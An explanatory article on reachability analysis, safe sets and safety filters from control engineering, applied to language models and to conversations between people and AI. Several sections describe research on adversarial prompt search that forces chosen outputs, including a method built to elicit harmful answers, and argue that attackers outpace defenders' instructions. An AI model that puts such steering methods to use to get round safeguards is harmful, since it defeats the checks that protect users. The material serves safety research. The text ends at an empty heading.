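# Reachability and safe sets applied to the safety of generative AI models

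## What do reachability and safe sets mean in control engineering?

Reachability analysis is a part of control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines and processes. It determines which conditions a system can get into, and from which conditions a controller can still prevent failure. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a 2017 tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues, lists automatic landing, aerial refuelling and path planning for many vehicles among its uses. The conditions from which a controller can permanently avoid failure make up the system's safe set. A system that stays in its safe set never fails, so engineers can run an untrusted controller under a supervisor that overrides only the moves that would take the system out of the set. Since 2023 researchers have tried to do the same with language models and other generative AI models.

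A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes a vector of numbers through a series of processing stages called layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The program either always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt should always yield the same text.

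### Doomed before anything has gone wrong

The state of a system describes it now in enough detail to predict what it may do next. For a car heading towards a wall, the state is the car's distance to the wall and its speed. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state, and the control input (or action) is what a controller can choose to influence that state, here how hard to brake. Engineers then define a failure set, the states that count as harm and that the system must never enter. A margin function assigns each state a number, positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of the field, gives the signed distance to the failure set as the typical choice. For the car, this is the distance to the wall.

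Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Stopping takes 4 seconds and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. If the driver brakes fully 50 m from the wall, the car stops with 10 m to spare. At 35 m, the car can no longer stop in time, although its margin is still positive, at +35. Even under full braking, it hits the wall about 2.6 seconds later at about 7 m/s.

The safety value function V captures the difference. V is the smallest margin the system will ever reach from a state if it does its best to avoid failure, and a negative value means that the system can no longer avoid it. The car's value is +10 at 50 m and −5 at 35 m. (To get the negative number, let the car in the model run on through the wall and stop 5 m behind it.) For any speed up to the wall the formula is

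V = distance − speed²/10,

and the safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more.

The safe set is therefore smaller than the set of states in which no failure has occurred, and Hsu and colleagues warn against confusing the two. Their example is a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) describes a car closing on stopped traffic. Accelerating causes no collision at that moment, but it can make a collision a few moments later unavoidable.

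The useful safe set is the largest one, which contains every state from which some way of acting avoids failure for all future time. Computing it is much harder than finding some safe set, which is easy. For example, the states in which a car is parked form a safe set, because the car can stay still and never hit a wall.

### The safety Bellman equation

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest safe set by solving an optimal control problem for V. In discrete time, with s for the state, a for the control input and f for the dynamics, V satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

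V(s) = min{ margin(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

The value of a state is the lower of its own margin and the value of the best state the controller can reach next. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) starts from this definition before applying it to a robot's learned representation of the world. Suppose the car is 35 m from the wall and the driver decides once per second. One second of full braking leaves the car 17.5 m from the wall at 15 m/s, where V = 17.5 − 22.5 = −5. One second at constant speed leaves it 15 m away at 20 m/s, where V = 15 − 40 = −25. The better choice gives −5 and the present margin is +35, so the value is −5, as before.

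Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour or predictions from trial runs, normally uses a different quantity, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. In a sum, good moments can make up for bad ones. Safety in this sense depends on the worst moment, so later success can't make up for a failure. For example, a run with margins 9, 9, −1 and 9 has a larger sum than a run that stays at 2 for all four steps (26 against 8, before discounting). But the first run enters the failure set, because its minimum margin is −1, while the second run's minimum is 2.

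### An opponent and a time horizon

Real systems also meet wind, wear and other traffic. Engineers collect such influences in a disturbance d and, in the worst-case version of the theory, treat it as an opponent who pushes the system towards failure:

V(s) = min{ margin(s), max over a of min over d of V(f(s, a, d)) }

The controller moves first, and the opponent responds knowing that move. In continuous time, Bansal and colleagues describe this as an instantaneous informational advantage for the opponent. They add that the assumption makes sense even if the opponent is wind that doesn't react to the pilot, because one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for the control the pilot has chosen. Their standard example treats one aircraft as the controller and another as the opponent, and defines failure as the two coming within the five-mile horizontal separation that American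 rules require.

The opponent's choices need a bound. If the road may be wet, so that full braking gives anything between 4 and 5 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance from 20 m/s rises to 50 m, and the value for the car at 50 m falls from +10 to 0. Without a bound, the brakes might do nothing, and no moving car would be safe. Bajcsy and Fisac note that in aircraft collision avoidance, engineers set the bounds by limiting each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. A probabilistic version of the theory replaces the bounded opponent with a probability distribution and requires only that the probability of failure stay below a chosen level, so failures can happen even when every assumption holds.

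The backward reachable tube contains the states from which the system cannot avoid failing at some point within a limited time horizon. The related backward reachable set contains only the states that lead to failure exactly at the end of the horizon, which is seldom what a safety engineer wants to know. The car at 35 m and 20 m/s can delay the crash for 2.6 seconds, so it lies outside the two-second tube but inside the three-second tube. The tube grows as the horizon lengthens, and the states it never includes form the safe set.

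The classical computation works backwards in time. It lays a grid over the state space, sets V equal to the margin at every grid point, and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Each pass extends the calculation one time step further ahead. The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the car needs 10,000 points, and a system with six variables needs a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous state variables for general nonlinear dynamics.

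### Learning the value function

Beyond that limit, researchers approximate V by reinforcement learning, usually with a neural network in place of the grid. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) explains why the safety Bellman equation can't be used directly for this. The corresponding equation for discounted sums is a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the gap between any two guesses by a fixed factor, so every starting guess converges to the same solution. The safety equation is not a contraction, and it can have false solutions. For example, if no margin is lower than −100, a function equal to −1,000 everywhere also satisfies it, because the minimum of any margin and −1,000 is −1,000. The grid computation avoids this false solution by starting from the margins, but a network that starts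 from random guesses may not.

The remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · margin(s) + γ · min{ margin(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

One can read γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ, it ends immediately and only the present margin counts. This equation is a contraction with a single solution, which approaches the true V as γ approaches 1. In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) showed that standard learning algorithms can use this equation to approximate the safe set. They checked the results against analytic and numerical solutions where those exist, and also applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

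Discounting can make an unsafe state look safe. For the earlier example of the doomed car at 35 m, computed in one-second steps under full braking, γ = 0.99 gives a discounted value of about −4.3, close to the true −5. With γ = 0.9 the value is about +2, because the large present margin outweighs a crash a few steps away. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) show in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that discounting is guaranteed to err on the cautious side for tasks that combine reaching a goal with avoiding failure, but they point out that the earlier, safety-only form has no such guarantee.

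In practice, engineers raise γ during training. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of falls and collisions in humanoid robots, raises it from 0.9 to 0.99 in the baseline for its own method. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) offers a more thorough fix, which multiplies each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time. A positive factor cannot change a margin's sign, so doomed states keep their negative values, and the paper proves that the equation is still a contraction. It works this out for reaching a target and notes that the same argument applies to avoidance. However, the value of a distant failure is then close to zero, so a small fitting error can flip its sign.

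### Forward invariance and control barrier functions

A second family of methods looks for any adequate set that the system can be kept in, rather than the largest safe set. A set is forward invariant if a trajectory that starts inside it never leaves. The set can be described by a smooth function h that is zero or positive inside and negative outside. By a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s, the test for forward invariance is that h must not be falling along a trajectory at the boundary, where h is zero.

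Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, extend this test from the boundary to the whole set. Their h is a control barrier function if in every state some available control input achieves

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may fall, but more slowly the closer it is to zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. Any sufficiently smooth controller that respects the inequality keeps the system in the set, provided that h has a nonzero slope at the boundary. The inequality also drives the system back if noise or a modelling error has pushed it slightly outside.

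For the car, h = distance − speed²/10 works. Under full braking h stays constant, because the distance and the stopping distance, speed²/10, shrink at the same rate. At a constant 20 m/s, h falls by 20 m every second. With α(h) = h and time in seconds, the inequality at that speed requires no braking at 60 m, at least 2.5 m/s² at 50 m, 3.75 m/s² at 45 m and the full 5 m/s² at 40 m.

The distance to the wall is not a valid barrier function on its own. Its rate of change is minus the speed, and the brakes cannot change the speed instantly, so a fast car close to the wall violates the inequality whatever the driver does. A valid barrier function has to account for the stopping distance, so someone has to build knowledge of the dynamics into it. One method in Ames and colleagues fixes an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and assigns each state the smallest margin that occurs while the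 system carries out the manoeuvre from that state. For the car, this gives the same function as V. In general the two differ, and a barrier function may describe a much smaller set than the largest safe one. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated system remains hard.

### Safety filters

A safety filter applies these functions to a running system. It has a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a switching rule that determines when to override the proposed action. The supervised controller may be a person or an untested neural network, and the filter works without information about the controller's goals.

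The filter allows the proposed action if V would stay at zero or above in the next state, even under the worst disturbance. Otherwise, it carries out the action that maximises V. Suppose the filter decides once per second and the driver keeps the speed at 20 m/s. If the car is 61 m from the wall, it will be 41 m away at the next decision, with V = +1, so the filter does nothing. At 59 m, the car would next be 39 m away, with V = −1, so the filter brakes. If the filter decided ten times per second, it could wait until 42 m to brake.

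Such a filter is least restrictive because it overrides only actions that would take the system out of the largest safe set at the next step. A filter that forbade driving above walking pace would also prevent the crash, but it would make the car less useful. The switching rule causes jerky motion when the controller keeps pushing towards the boundary, because each push triggers a full override. Barrier functions give a smoother intervention. At each moment, a small optimisation finds the control input closest to the proposed one that still satisfies the barrier inequality, so the car brakes gently at first and harder as it nears the wall.

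Other filters use no value function and instead simulate the proposed action followed by the fallback policy. They allow the action only if the simulation ends in a known safe condition, such as standstill. Hsu and colleagues show that all these designs rely on the same argument. Every action the filter allows leads to a state from which the fallback still works, so the fallback remains available at every step, even if the filter never uses it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a real machine also needs state estimates recent enough to act on, computations that meet the control deadline, and a backup plan for when the optimisation finds no solution.

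### What the guarantee rests on

A guarantee of this kind is conditional. It rules out a specified failure under stated conditions, and the conditions can break in separate ways:

- The model of the dynamics must be correct, and the controller must know the state. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² where the model has 5, a car at 45 m and 20 m/s has a computed value of +5 and a true value of −5.
- The failure set must be correct. A cyclist standing in front of the wall changes nothing in V if the margin function measures only the distance to the wall.
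- Disturbances must stay within their bounds. Calculations for a wet road do not cover ice.
- The controller must have enough authority over the system, from the state in which the filter takes over. A filter that someone switches on at 35 m cannot save the car, however good its calculations are.
- V must be accurate, at least in its sign. An error of 6 m at 35 m turns −5 into +1, and the filter lets the car drive on.

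The last premise no longer holds when a neural network learns V. On a grid, the error is numerical, and a finer grid reduces it. A network is fitted to a sample of states, and a good fit there does not by itself bound its error at other states. Chen and colleagues likewise note that training a barrier function enforces the inequality only at sampled states, while the guarantee requires it throughout a continuous space, so the learned function needs separate verification. The 2023 review by Hsu and colleagues states that filters with neural value functions come with no guarantees, though they have proved useful in practice.

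Several methods recover part of the missing guarantee. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) allows an action only if its learned value exceeds a small positive threshold. This helps when errors are smaller than the threshold, but the threshold cannot ensure that they are. Statistical theory can supply a probability of safety if deployment resembles training. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues treat the learned policy as untrusted and simulate its consequences before each action, which restores a firm guarantee but requires a trustworthy model of the dynamics. Engineers have such models for cars and aircraft, but whether anything comparable exists for a language model is a separate question. If a system also learns its dynamics and failure set from data, the guarantee can no longer assume that those are correct either. Nakamura and colleagues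 acknowledge that, for their robot, even a perfectly solved value function would assure safety only with respect to the data used to train its world model and failure classifier.

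## How can a language model be described as a dynamical system, and what can a prompt make it say?

In one respect, engineers know the dynamics of a language model better than those of a car. The rule that turns a text into probabilities for the next token is a program, and anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers set in training) can run it as often as they like. It is less clear what should count as the state, how long one time step lasts and who holds the controls. Researchers use four descriptions:

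| Description | State | One time step | Control input | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | All tokens so far, or stored data equivalent to them | One new token | A token that a user or program adds to the text | The text becomes harmful |
| Layer by layer | The hidden states of all tokens at one layer | One layer | A change to the hidden states (steering) | The hidden states enter a region that leads to harmful text |
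| Turn by turn | The conversation so far | One message and one reply | The user's message or the AI's reply, depending on who counts as the controller | A harmful reply, or harm to the user |
| Action by action | The environment and the agent's record of it | One action, such as running a command | The agent's action | A harmful event, such as the loss of a file |

A guarantee for one description doesn't automatically hold for another. GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers. A controller that keeps the hidden states in a good region through all 12 has secured one token, and then the next token starts again at the first layer. The definition of a safe set, however, demands safety for all future time, and within a single pass through the layers there is no such future. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*,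 criticises control papers for running the two descriptions together. The pass through the layers is deterministic and short, while the generation of tokens is random and has no fixed end. (Some barrier methods with proofs even treat depth as continuous time.)

Bajcsy and Fisac use the turn-by-turn description in the safety game they propose between a person and an AI. For agents, Pakniyat uses a system with two modes. The model writes until its text contains a call to an outside tool. Generation then stops while the tool runs, and resumes once a program has added the tool's result to the text. The text therefore records only what the tools have reported about the environment. If another program then deletes a file, the text does not reflect the change, so the text alone is not a complete state for an agent.

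### Which state determines what comes next?

A state must contain all the information from the system's history that helps predict what comes next, a requirement called the Markov property. The safety Bellman equation depends on this property because the equation assigns each state a single value, regardless of how the system got there.

For text generation, the list of all tokens so far has the property, since the model computes its probabilities from these tokens and nothing else. The stored data that programs use to speed up generation have it too. In every layer, a model computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value. The key helps determine how strongly later tokens draw on this token, and the value is what they draw. Programs keep these vectors in a key-value cache so that they needn't compute them again. A token can only look backwards, so later tokens never change the entries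 of earlier ones, and Pakniyat proves that the cache is an exact state. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes one step of generation as

(new cache, output vector) = F(old cache, latest token),

and the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the output vector. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) points out that F is deterministic and treats the chosen token as the action. All the randomness lies in the choice of that token.

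The cache is too large a state for grid-based reachability methods, which work only up to about six dimensions. In each of its 12 layers, GPT-2-small stores a key and a value of 768 numbers each for every token, or 18,432 numbers per token. At the model's limit of 1,024 tokens, the cache holds about 19 million numbers. Because the cache grows with each token, *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) rejects it as a state for its own theory, which requires a state of fixed size.

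If a program drops the oldest tokens once the text exceeds the maximum length, the number of possible states is finite. Pakniyat shows that greedy decoding then ends in a loop, because a deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually revisit one. Listing all states to compute the safe set exactly is possible only in principle. GPT-2-small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^4,814 different texts of maximum length.

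Researchers therefore look for something smaller, and a single hidden state is the obvious candidate. In GPT-2-small it has 768 numbers, however long the text is. BRT-Align, a method for anticipating harmful text, uses a state of fixed size. The final hidden state of the latest token determines the probabilities for the next token, but the token after that also depends on the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which the hidden state does not include. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the hidden state as both contributing to the prediction of the next token and producing the keys and values that later positions use.

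A state that leaves out too much of the text can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose half of all users ask a model for five edible mushrooms and the other half for five poisonous ones, and the model always answers correctly. An analyst uses a state that records only whether the model has just written an item number. After the first mushroom and the number 2, both kinds of list are in the same state. In the analyst's data, the next mushroom is poisonous half the time, so the analyst predicts a 50% chance of a poisonous mushroom for both lists. The true chance is 0% for the edible list and 100% for the poisonous one.

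The error grows over several steps. Predicting from the summary alone means giving each of the remaining four mushrooms an independent 50% chance of being edible, so the chance that all four are edible comes out at 1 in 16, or about 6%. The true chance across all users is 50%, because the request determined from the start whether they would all be edible. A safety value computed from this summary would be the same for both lists, so a filter using it would have to stop both or neither.

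A real hidden state contains much more than this summary. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. The proof assumes random starting weights, ordinary training and smooth components. No two prompts had the same hidden state in billions of comparisons on six models. In exact arithmetic, the last hidden state therefore determines the whole text and everything that can follow from it, so it has the Markov property after all.

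The proof guarantees that two vectors differ, but not that a monitor can learn which differences matter ten sentences later. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for reconstructing a prompt needs the hidden states at every position. They say the last state alone is enough in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work. Storing the numbers at lower precision, as many programs do to save memory, can also make two different states identical. Anyone who builds a safety method on one hidden state therefore has to test how well that state predicts the later text.

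### The first studies of prompts as controls

The previous section covered the states from which a controller can avoid failure. Control engineers also ask which outcomes they can bring about from a given state by choosing the control inputs. These outcomes form the reachable set. A system is controllable if it can get from every state to every desired outcome. For a language model, the most obvious control input is the prompt. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside edits to a model's weights and changes to its hidden states.

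*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, May 2023) was the first paper to define controllability formally for language models. It appeared after users had prompted a popular chatbot to make statements that readers found spooky or outrageous. The paper defines the model's state as a sliding window of the most recent tokens. At each step, the window drops its oldest token and adds a new one. In a conversation, the user and the chatbot take turns supplying the new tokens.

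The paper's reachable set contains the complete sentences that the model can generate from a given starting token. If tokens are picked with enough randomness, this set includes every possible sequence, and most of these are gibberish. The paper therefore also defines a smaller set of sentences that the model produces with a probability of at least θ. It calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model produce that sentence almost surely in a limited number of steps. A sentence counts as meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the internet.

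Soatto and colleagues concluded that well-trained chatbots are controllable in the space of meanings, so a skilled adversary could steer them to any meaning. The argument depends on a postulate that the model's map from meanings to meanings is effectively one-to-one and reaches every meaning. They called this postulate the most fragile part of their analysis and said that no feasible experiment could test it. Their experiments examined whether language models can judge the meaning of sentences, not whether prompts can produce particular sentences.

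In the same paper, Soatto and colleagues gave the defender a control input, such as an extra instruction that the designer inserts into the conversation. The defender should maximise the number of turns the adversary needs to reach toxic text, while altering harmless replies as little as possible. This resembles the safety filters of control engineering, but it requires the defender to optimise against the best possible adversary. They did not expect a workable solution for real chatbots without much simpler assumptions about the dynamics. They also proposed simulating continuations of an unfinished text to estimate the probability that it ends in a toxic state, so that the defender can act early. They argued against keeping toxic text out of training, since a chatbot trained without it recognises it less reliably.

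Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, dropped the notion of meaning and worked with tokens. In their definition, the controller decides at each step whether to add a token of its own or leave the step to the model. An output y is reachable from a text x if some prompt makes the model produce exactly y immediately afterwards. (They exclude the trivial solution, in which the controller writes y itself.) The model is controllable if every output is reachable from every text, which nobody could check. For experiments, they therefore introduced k-ε controllability. Given a collection of texts x with target outputs y, it requires that

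Pr(no prompt of at most k tokens makes the model continue x with y) ≤ ε.

They also proved a limit for one self-attention head, the kind of component through which tokens exchange information. For each token, the head computes a weighted average of value vectors. If a prompt stands in front of the text, one part of this average comes from the text and the other from the prompt. To hit a target output, the prompt's part has to cancel any component of the text's part that points away from the target. Let D be the size of this component when the head processes the text alone. Then k prompt tokens cannot reach the target if, for any token of the text,

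D > k · γ, where γ = (e^α / g) · σ · M.

M is the maximum length of a prompt vector, and σ is the most the head can stretch a vector when it computes values. The value vector of one prompt token therefore has length at most σ · M. The largest raw weight the head can give this token is e^α, and g is the total raw weight of the text. Together, these quantities determine γ, the most that each prompt token can cancel. If D is 1 and γ is 0.2, four tokens are too few, but the theorem doesn't settle whether five are enough. The theorem can only rule outputs out, and it covers a single head, while GPT-2-small has 144 heads with further processing in between.

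Bhargava and colleagues tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b using 5,000 excerpts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles. For each excerpt, a program searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, when placed before the excerpt, made the model produce a chosen next token under greedy decoding. For the longer prompts, the program used greedy coordinate gradient, a method that other researchers had developed to make models give harmful answers.

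The token that actually comes next in the article was reachable over 97% of the time. In a second test with 25 excerpts, the model's 75 most likely next tokens were reachable at least 85% of the time. When the targets came from the whole vocabulary, the search succeeded for 46% of them with Falcon-7b. Among these successes, unlikely tokens needed prompts only slightly longer than likely ones did, and a few of the lowest-ranked tokens became the most likely next token with a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

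These figures are lower bounds, because the search may miss prompts that work. They also cover only one output token, and steering a whole answer may be much harder. Pakniyat also objects that formulations of this kind treat the control input as a continuation of the text in one place and as a change to its beginning in another. In these experiments, the input changed the beginning. The search fixed the prompt before the model wrote anything, so unlike a driver or an autopilot, the controller never reacted to what it was controlling.

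### Estimating the reachable set by sampling

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) study whole replies over several turns and give a statistical guarantee for their estimates. The starting state is an opening text, and the control inputs are the user's messages. They measure a property of the model's reply, such as its number of characters or how formal it sounds. In their equations, each reply depends on the entire conversation so far. Because the method only records outputs, it doesn't need a compact state and avoids the Markov problem.

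The reachable set here contains the property values that some series of messages can produce after a given number of turns. To estimate it, Cheng and colleagues divide the range of values into N bins, such as ten bins for a formality score between 0 and 1. They draw messages at random from a chosen distribution, run m conversations from the same starting text and record which bins the replies fall into.

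The guarantee follows from a short calculation. If a bin has a probability of at least p, all m conversations miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)^m. The probability that they miss at least one of up to N such bins is therefore at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below a chosen error rate δ, one needs

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

and at least N conversations in any case. For ten bins with p and δ both at 5%, that makes 104. Cheng and colleagues checked this case on the language model Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 replies as a stand-in for the true distribution. In 200 repetitions, 104 conversations kept the promised error rate, and about 40 would have been enough.

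The calculation needs independent samples and a property with a limited range, but it assumes nothing about how the model works. As the paper stresses, the result applies only to the chosen message distribution, starting texts and measurement. It also does not cover any outcome with a probability below p.

Cheng and colleagues repeat the procedure for k randomly drawn starting texts and keep only the values that appear for all of them, to find out what a user can achieve from any starting text. They call a value controllable if a user can reach it from at least a fraction 1 − α of starting texts. The experiments used α = 10% and k = 61. A value that a user can reach from fewer than 90% of starting texts has less than a 0.2% chance of passing all 61 rounds, because 0.9^61 is about 0.0016. For the formality task, the method needed 204 conversations per starting text to keep the overall confidence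 at 95%, or 12,444 conversations per model.

The procedure may reject values that almost all starting texts can reach. A value reachable from 95% of them is controllable by definition, yet it passes 61 rounds only about 4% of the time. The paper states that its estimate leaves out no controllable values, which can't be right in such cases. So a value may be missing from the results because a few starting texts failed to reach it.

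The main text experiments used three small models. The user's first message contained the request and five worked examples. If the reply missed, the next message named the requested and the measured value and asked for another attempt, up to five turns in all. Under greedy decoding, the models covered the following shares of the requested ranges:

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
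| Formality from 0 to 1 | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Even or odd number | 0% | 100% | 50% |

No model did well on every task, and success at one task did little to predict success at another. Gemma3-4B covered the full range of formality but only half of the even-or-odd task, which is trivial for people. Without the worked examples, none of the three models covered the full range of formality within five turns. Feedback often led the models to overshoot. When asked for a 96% formal story, Qwen3-4B kept writing sentences that scored above 99%, even though it was told after each attempt that the result was too formal, and its fifth attempt repeated its second.

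Cheng and colleagues ran ten conversations per starting text for the string task and two for the number task. With p at 5%, their theorem requires at least 104 and 72, respectively. The smaller numbers can be enough under greedy decoding if the messages cover every possible request once. They are not enough if the program picks tokens at random, so a claim that some string length is unreachable is then not guaranteed.

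Larger models were easier to control. Within the Qwen3 family, coverage of the formality range rose steadily as models grew from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, but the match between requested and actual formality improved less. Even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

Four image models had similar problems. When prompts requested between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind, the best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by 3.5. The models tended to put objects in the centre of the picture when the prompt named a corner. For colour saturation, FLUX-s and SDXL covered the entire range, but the correlation between the requested and the actual saturation was below 0.1. Coverage only shows that each value appears for some prompt, so a model that varied its pictures at random, regardless of the prompt, could also reach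 100%.

### What a user can reach and what a defender can prevent

When a program draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, every text is reachable, even if very unlikely. Treating the random draw as a worst-case opponent, as the classical theory treats wind, would mean that no text is safe. The three studies avoid this by assuming greedy decoding or by ignoring outcomes below a threshold. But the ignored outcomes remain possible, and a user can make them likely. Bhargava and colleagues showed this experimentally for single tokens, using prompts to move some from the bottom of the ranking to the top. A chosen prompt may therefore reliably produce harmful text from a model that almost never writes it in response to ordinary prompts.

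Sampling can't easily close this gap. Cheng and colleagues suggest that safety studies use just two bins, safe and unsafe. With two bins, their formula requires about 3,700 conversations from each starting text to detect, with 95% confidence, a harmful outcome that occurs once in a thousand conversations, and 3.7 million for one that occurs once in a million. (For the paper's own example, with eight levels of toxicity and a threshold of one in a thousand, the paper gives 2,204, but the formula gives about 5,073.) These numbers also assume that users write messages like the sampled ones, which isn't true of an attacker with a search program. Falcon's vocabulary allows about 10^48 prompts of ten tokens, and random sampling would almost never find the few the attacker wants.

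Reachability by a user also answers a different question from the one a defender has. A user can cause harm if

there is a message for which the reply is harmful.

A defence holds if

for every message, the defender has some response that prevents the harm.

A prompt may draw a harmful answer from a model even if the company that runs it checks each answer and withholds the harmful ones. In the terms of the previous section, a conversation can be in the safe set even though the model would fail without this check. The experiments so far tested models without any such defence. An attacker may also be able to produce outputs that polite requests failed to produce in the GenCtrl experiments.

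One defence is to give a model standing instructions that apply to all its conversations, as companies commonly do. The 97% figure is not evidence that such instructions work, because the search found a separate prompt for each excerpt, with the target already known. A defender needs one instruction that works for conversations nobody has seen yet. The GenCtrl experiments come closer to this situation, since they use the same kind of request with 61 different starting texts, and the models often failed at simple tasks. An attacker who can search for prompts therefore has considerable control over at least the next token, much more than a defender has through instructions alone. Withholding a reply, changing the hidden states or blocking an agent's action gives the defender more control than an instruction does.

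## How is a conversation between a person and an AI posed as a safety problem?

A conversation can cause harm even if each message is harmless on its own. In an example from Bajcsy and Fisac, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, and the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave, where it can spark and start a fire. A program that checks each message for harmful content would find nothing wrong. The harm depends on what the child does next, so the chatbot has to anticipate that action, for example by telling the child to use a microwave-safe bowl.

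When Bajcsy and Fisac published their paper in 2024, developers mainly made models safe by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples and ratings from people. Bajcsy and Fisac argued that nobody can judge the consequences of an answer without considering how the user will react over time. They proposed treating the person and the AI as one dynamical system and giving the AI a safety filter. The paper is a research plan with definitions, a theorem and a few exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-4, but no working filter.

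### Needs as constraints

Bajcsy and Fisac separate a person's values from their needs. Values are what the person would like more of, and they become the objective the AI maximises. Needs are constraints that must always hold, and safety means that the person's critical needs stay satisfied. The child values quick and tasty popcorn but needs to stay unhurt. Because staying unhurt is a constraint, giving the child many good recipes cannot make up for causing a fire.

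Someone still has to specify the needs. The paper names four ways to do so, which differ in whether a need is common to everyone and whether anyone states it openly. In the kitchen, they could look like this:

| | Common to everyone | Specific to one person |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Factory rules: designers forbid advice that puts metal in a microwave | Direct feedback: the child mentions a severe nut allergy |
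| Unstated | Common sense: the model has learned from its training text that people want to avoid fires | Need reading: the model infers from the child's reactions that talk of fires is distressing |

To support the common-sense route, Bajcsy and Fisac showed GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot explains how to make popcorn in a bowl, and asked whether the user might have come to harm. GPT-4 replied that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that trapped steam could cause burns. They call this evidence anecdotal. The test also covered only recognizing a hazard in a finished conversation, whereas a filter must also predict which conversations will lead to one.

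### A game against a virtual user

The full state has three parts. The world state includes the bowl's material and whether the microwave is running. The human state contains what the child believes and intends. The AI's internal state is its learned representation of the whole situation, such as an encoding of the conversation so far. Nobody can observe all three, so the analysis uses only the AI's internal state z, which changes according to

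next z = f(z, AI's action, person's action, observation).

The observation covers anything else the AI learns about the world, for example from a photo of the kitchen.

The true failure set consists of states of the world and the person, such as one in which a child is injured. A car's computer can detect a collision, but a chatbot may have no way to detect an injury or the hurt its words cause. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore use an inferred failure set, which contains every internal state of the AI in which it judges that a failure may have occurred. The margin function is negative on this set.

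As with wind or a wet road, the analysis needs a bound on what the person may do. The bound is a set of allowable actions that depends on z. Designers can include every possible action or only reasonable ones, for instance by excluding people who knowingly harm themselves. The safety value is then

V(z) = max over AI policies of min over allowable human behaviour of the smallest margin at any future time.

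The minimum over human behaviour stands for a virtual adversary. The AI must cope with the worst the child might plausibly do, even though the child is not hostile. The calculation doesn't depend on which reactions are likely, so it also protects people who behave unusually. Bajcsy and Fisac hope this will make such models less useful for manipulating users, which they consider a possible misuse of future systems that plan many turns ahead.

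The bound determines when a filter has to intervene. Suppose the chatbot plans to tell the child, in three messages, to take a bowl, put it in the microwave, and heat it for four minutes.

- If the child does only what the latest message asks, a least restrictive filter can let the first two messages pass. The child may by then have put a metal bowl in the microwave, but the chatbot can still have it taken out. The filter needs to replace only the third message.
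- If the child may run ahead and start the microwave at any time, the filter must already change the first message and name a microwave-safe bowl, as in the paper's example.
- If the child may ignore every warning, no message is safe. V is negative before the conversation starts, and the filter cannot help.

The paper's solution thus assumes that the child will follow the advice and can recognise a microwave-safe bowl.

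A filter also needs a fallback policy, and it isn't obvious what that should be in a conversation. A stationary car stays safe, but a chatbot that stops replying once the metal bowl is in the microwave leaves the child to deal with the danger alone. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) later implemented part of the programme for AI agents in simulated driving and e-commerce, with guardrails that steer an agent out of danger.

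### Does the theorem hold?

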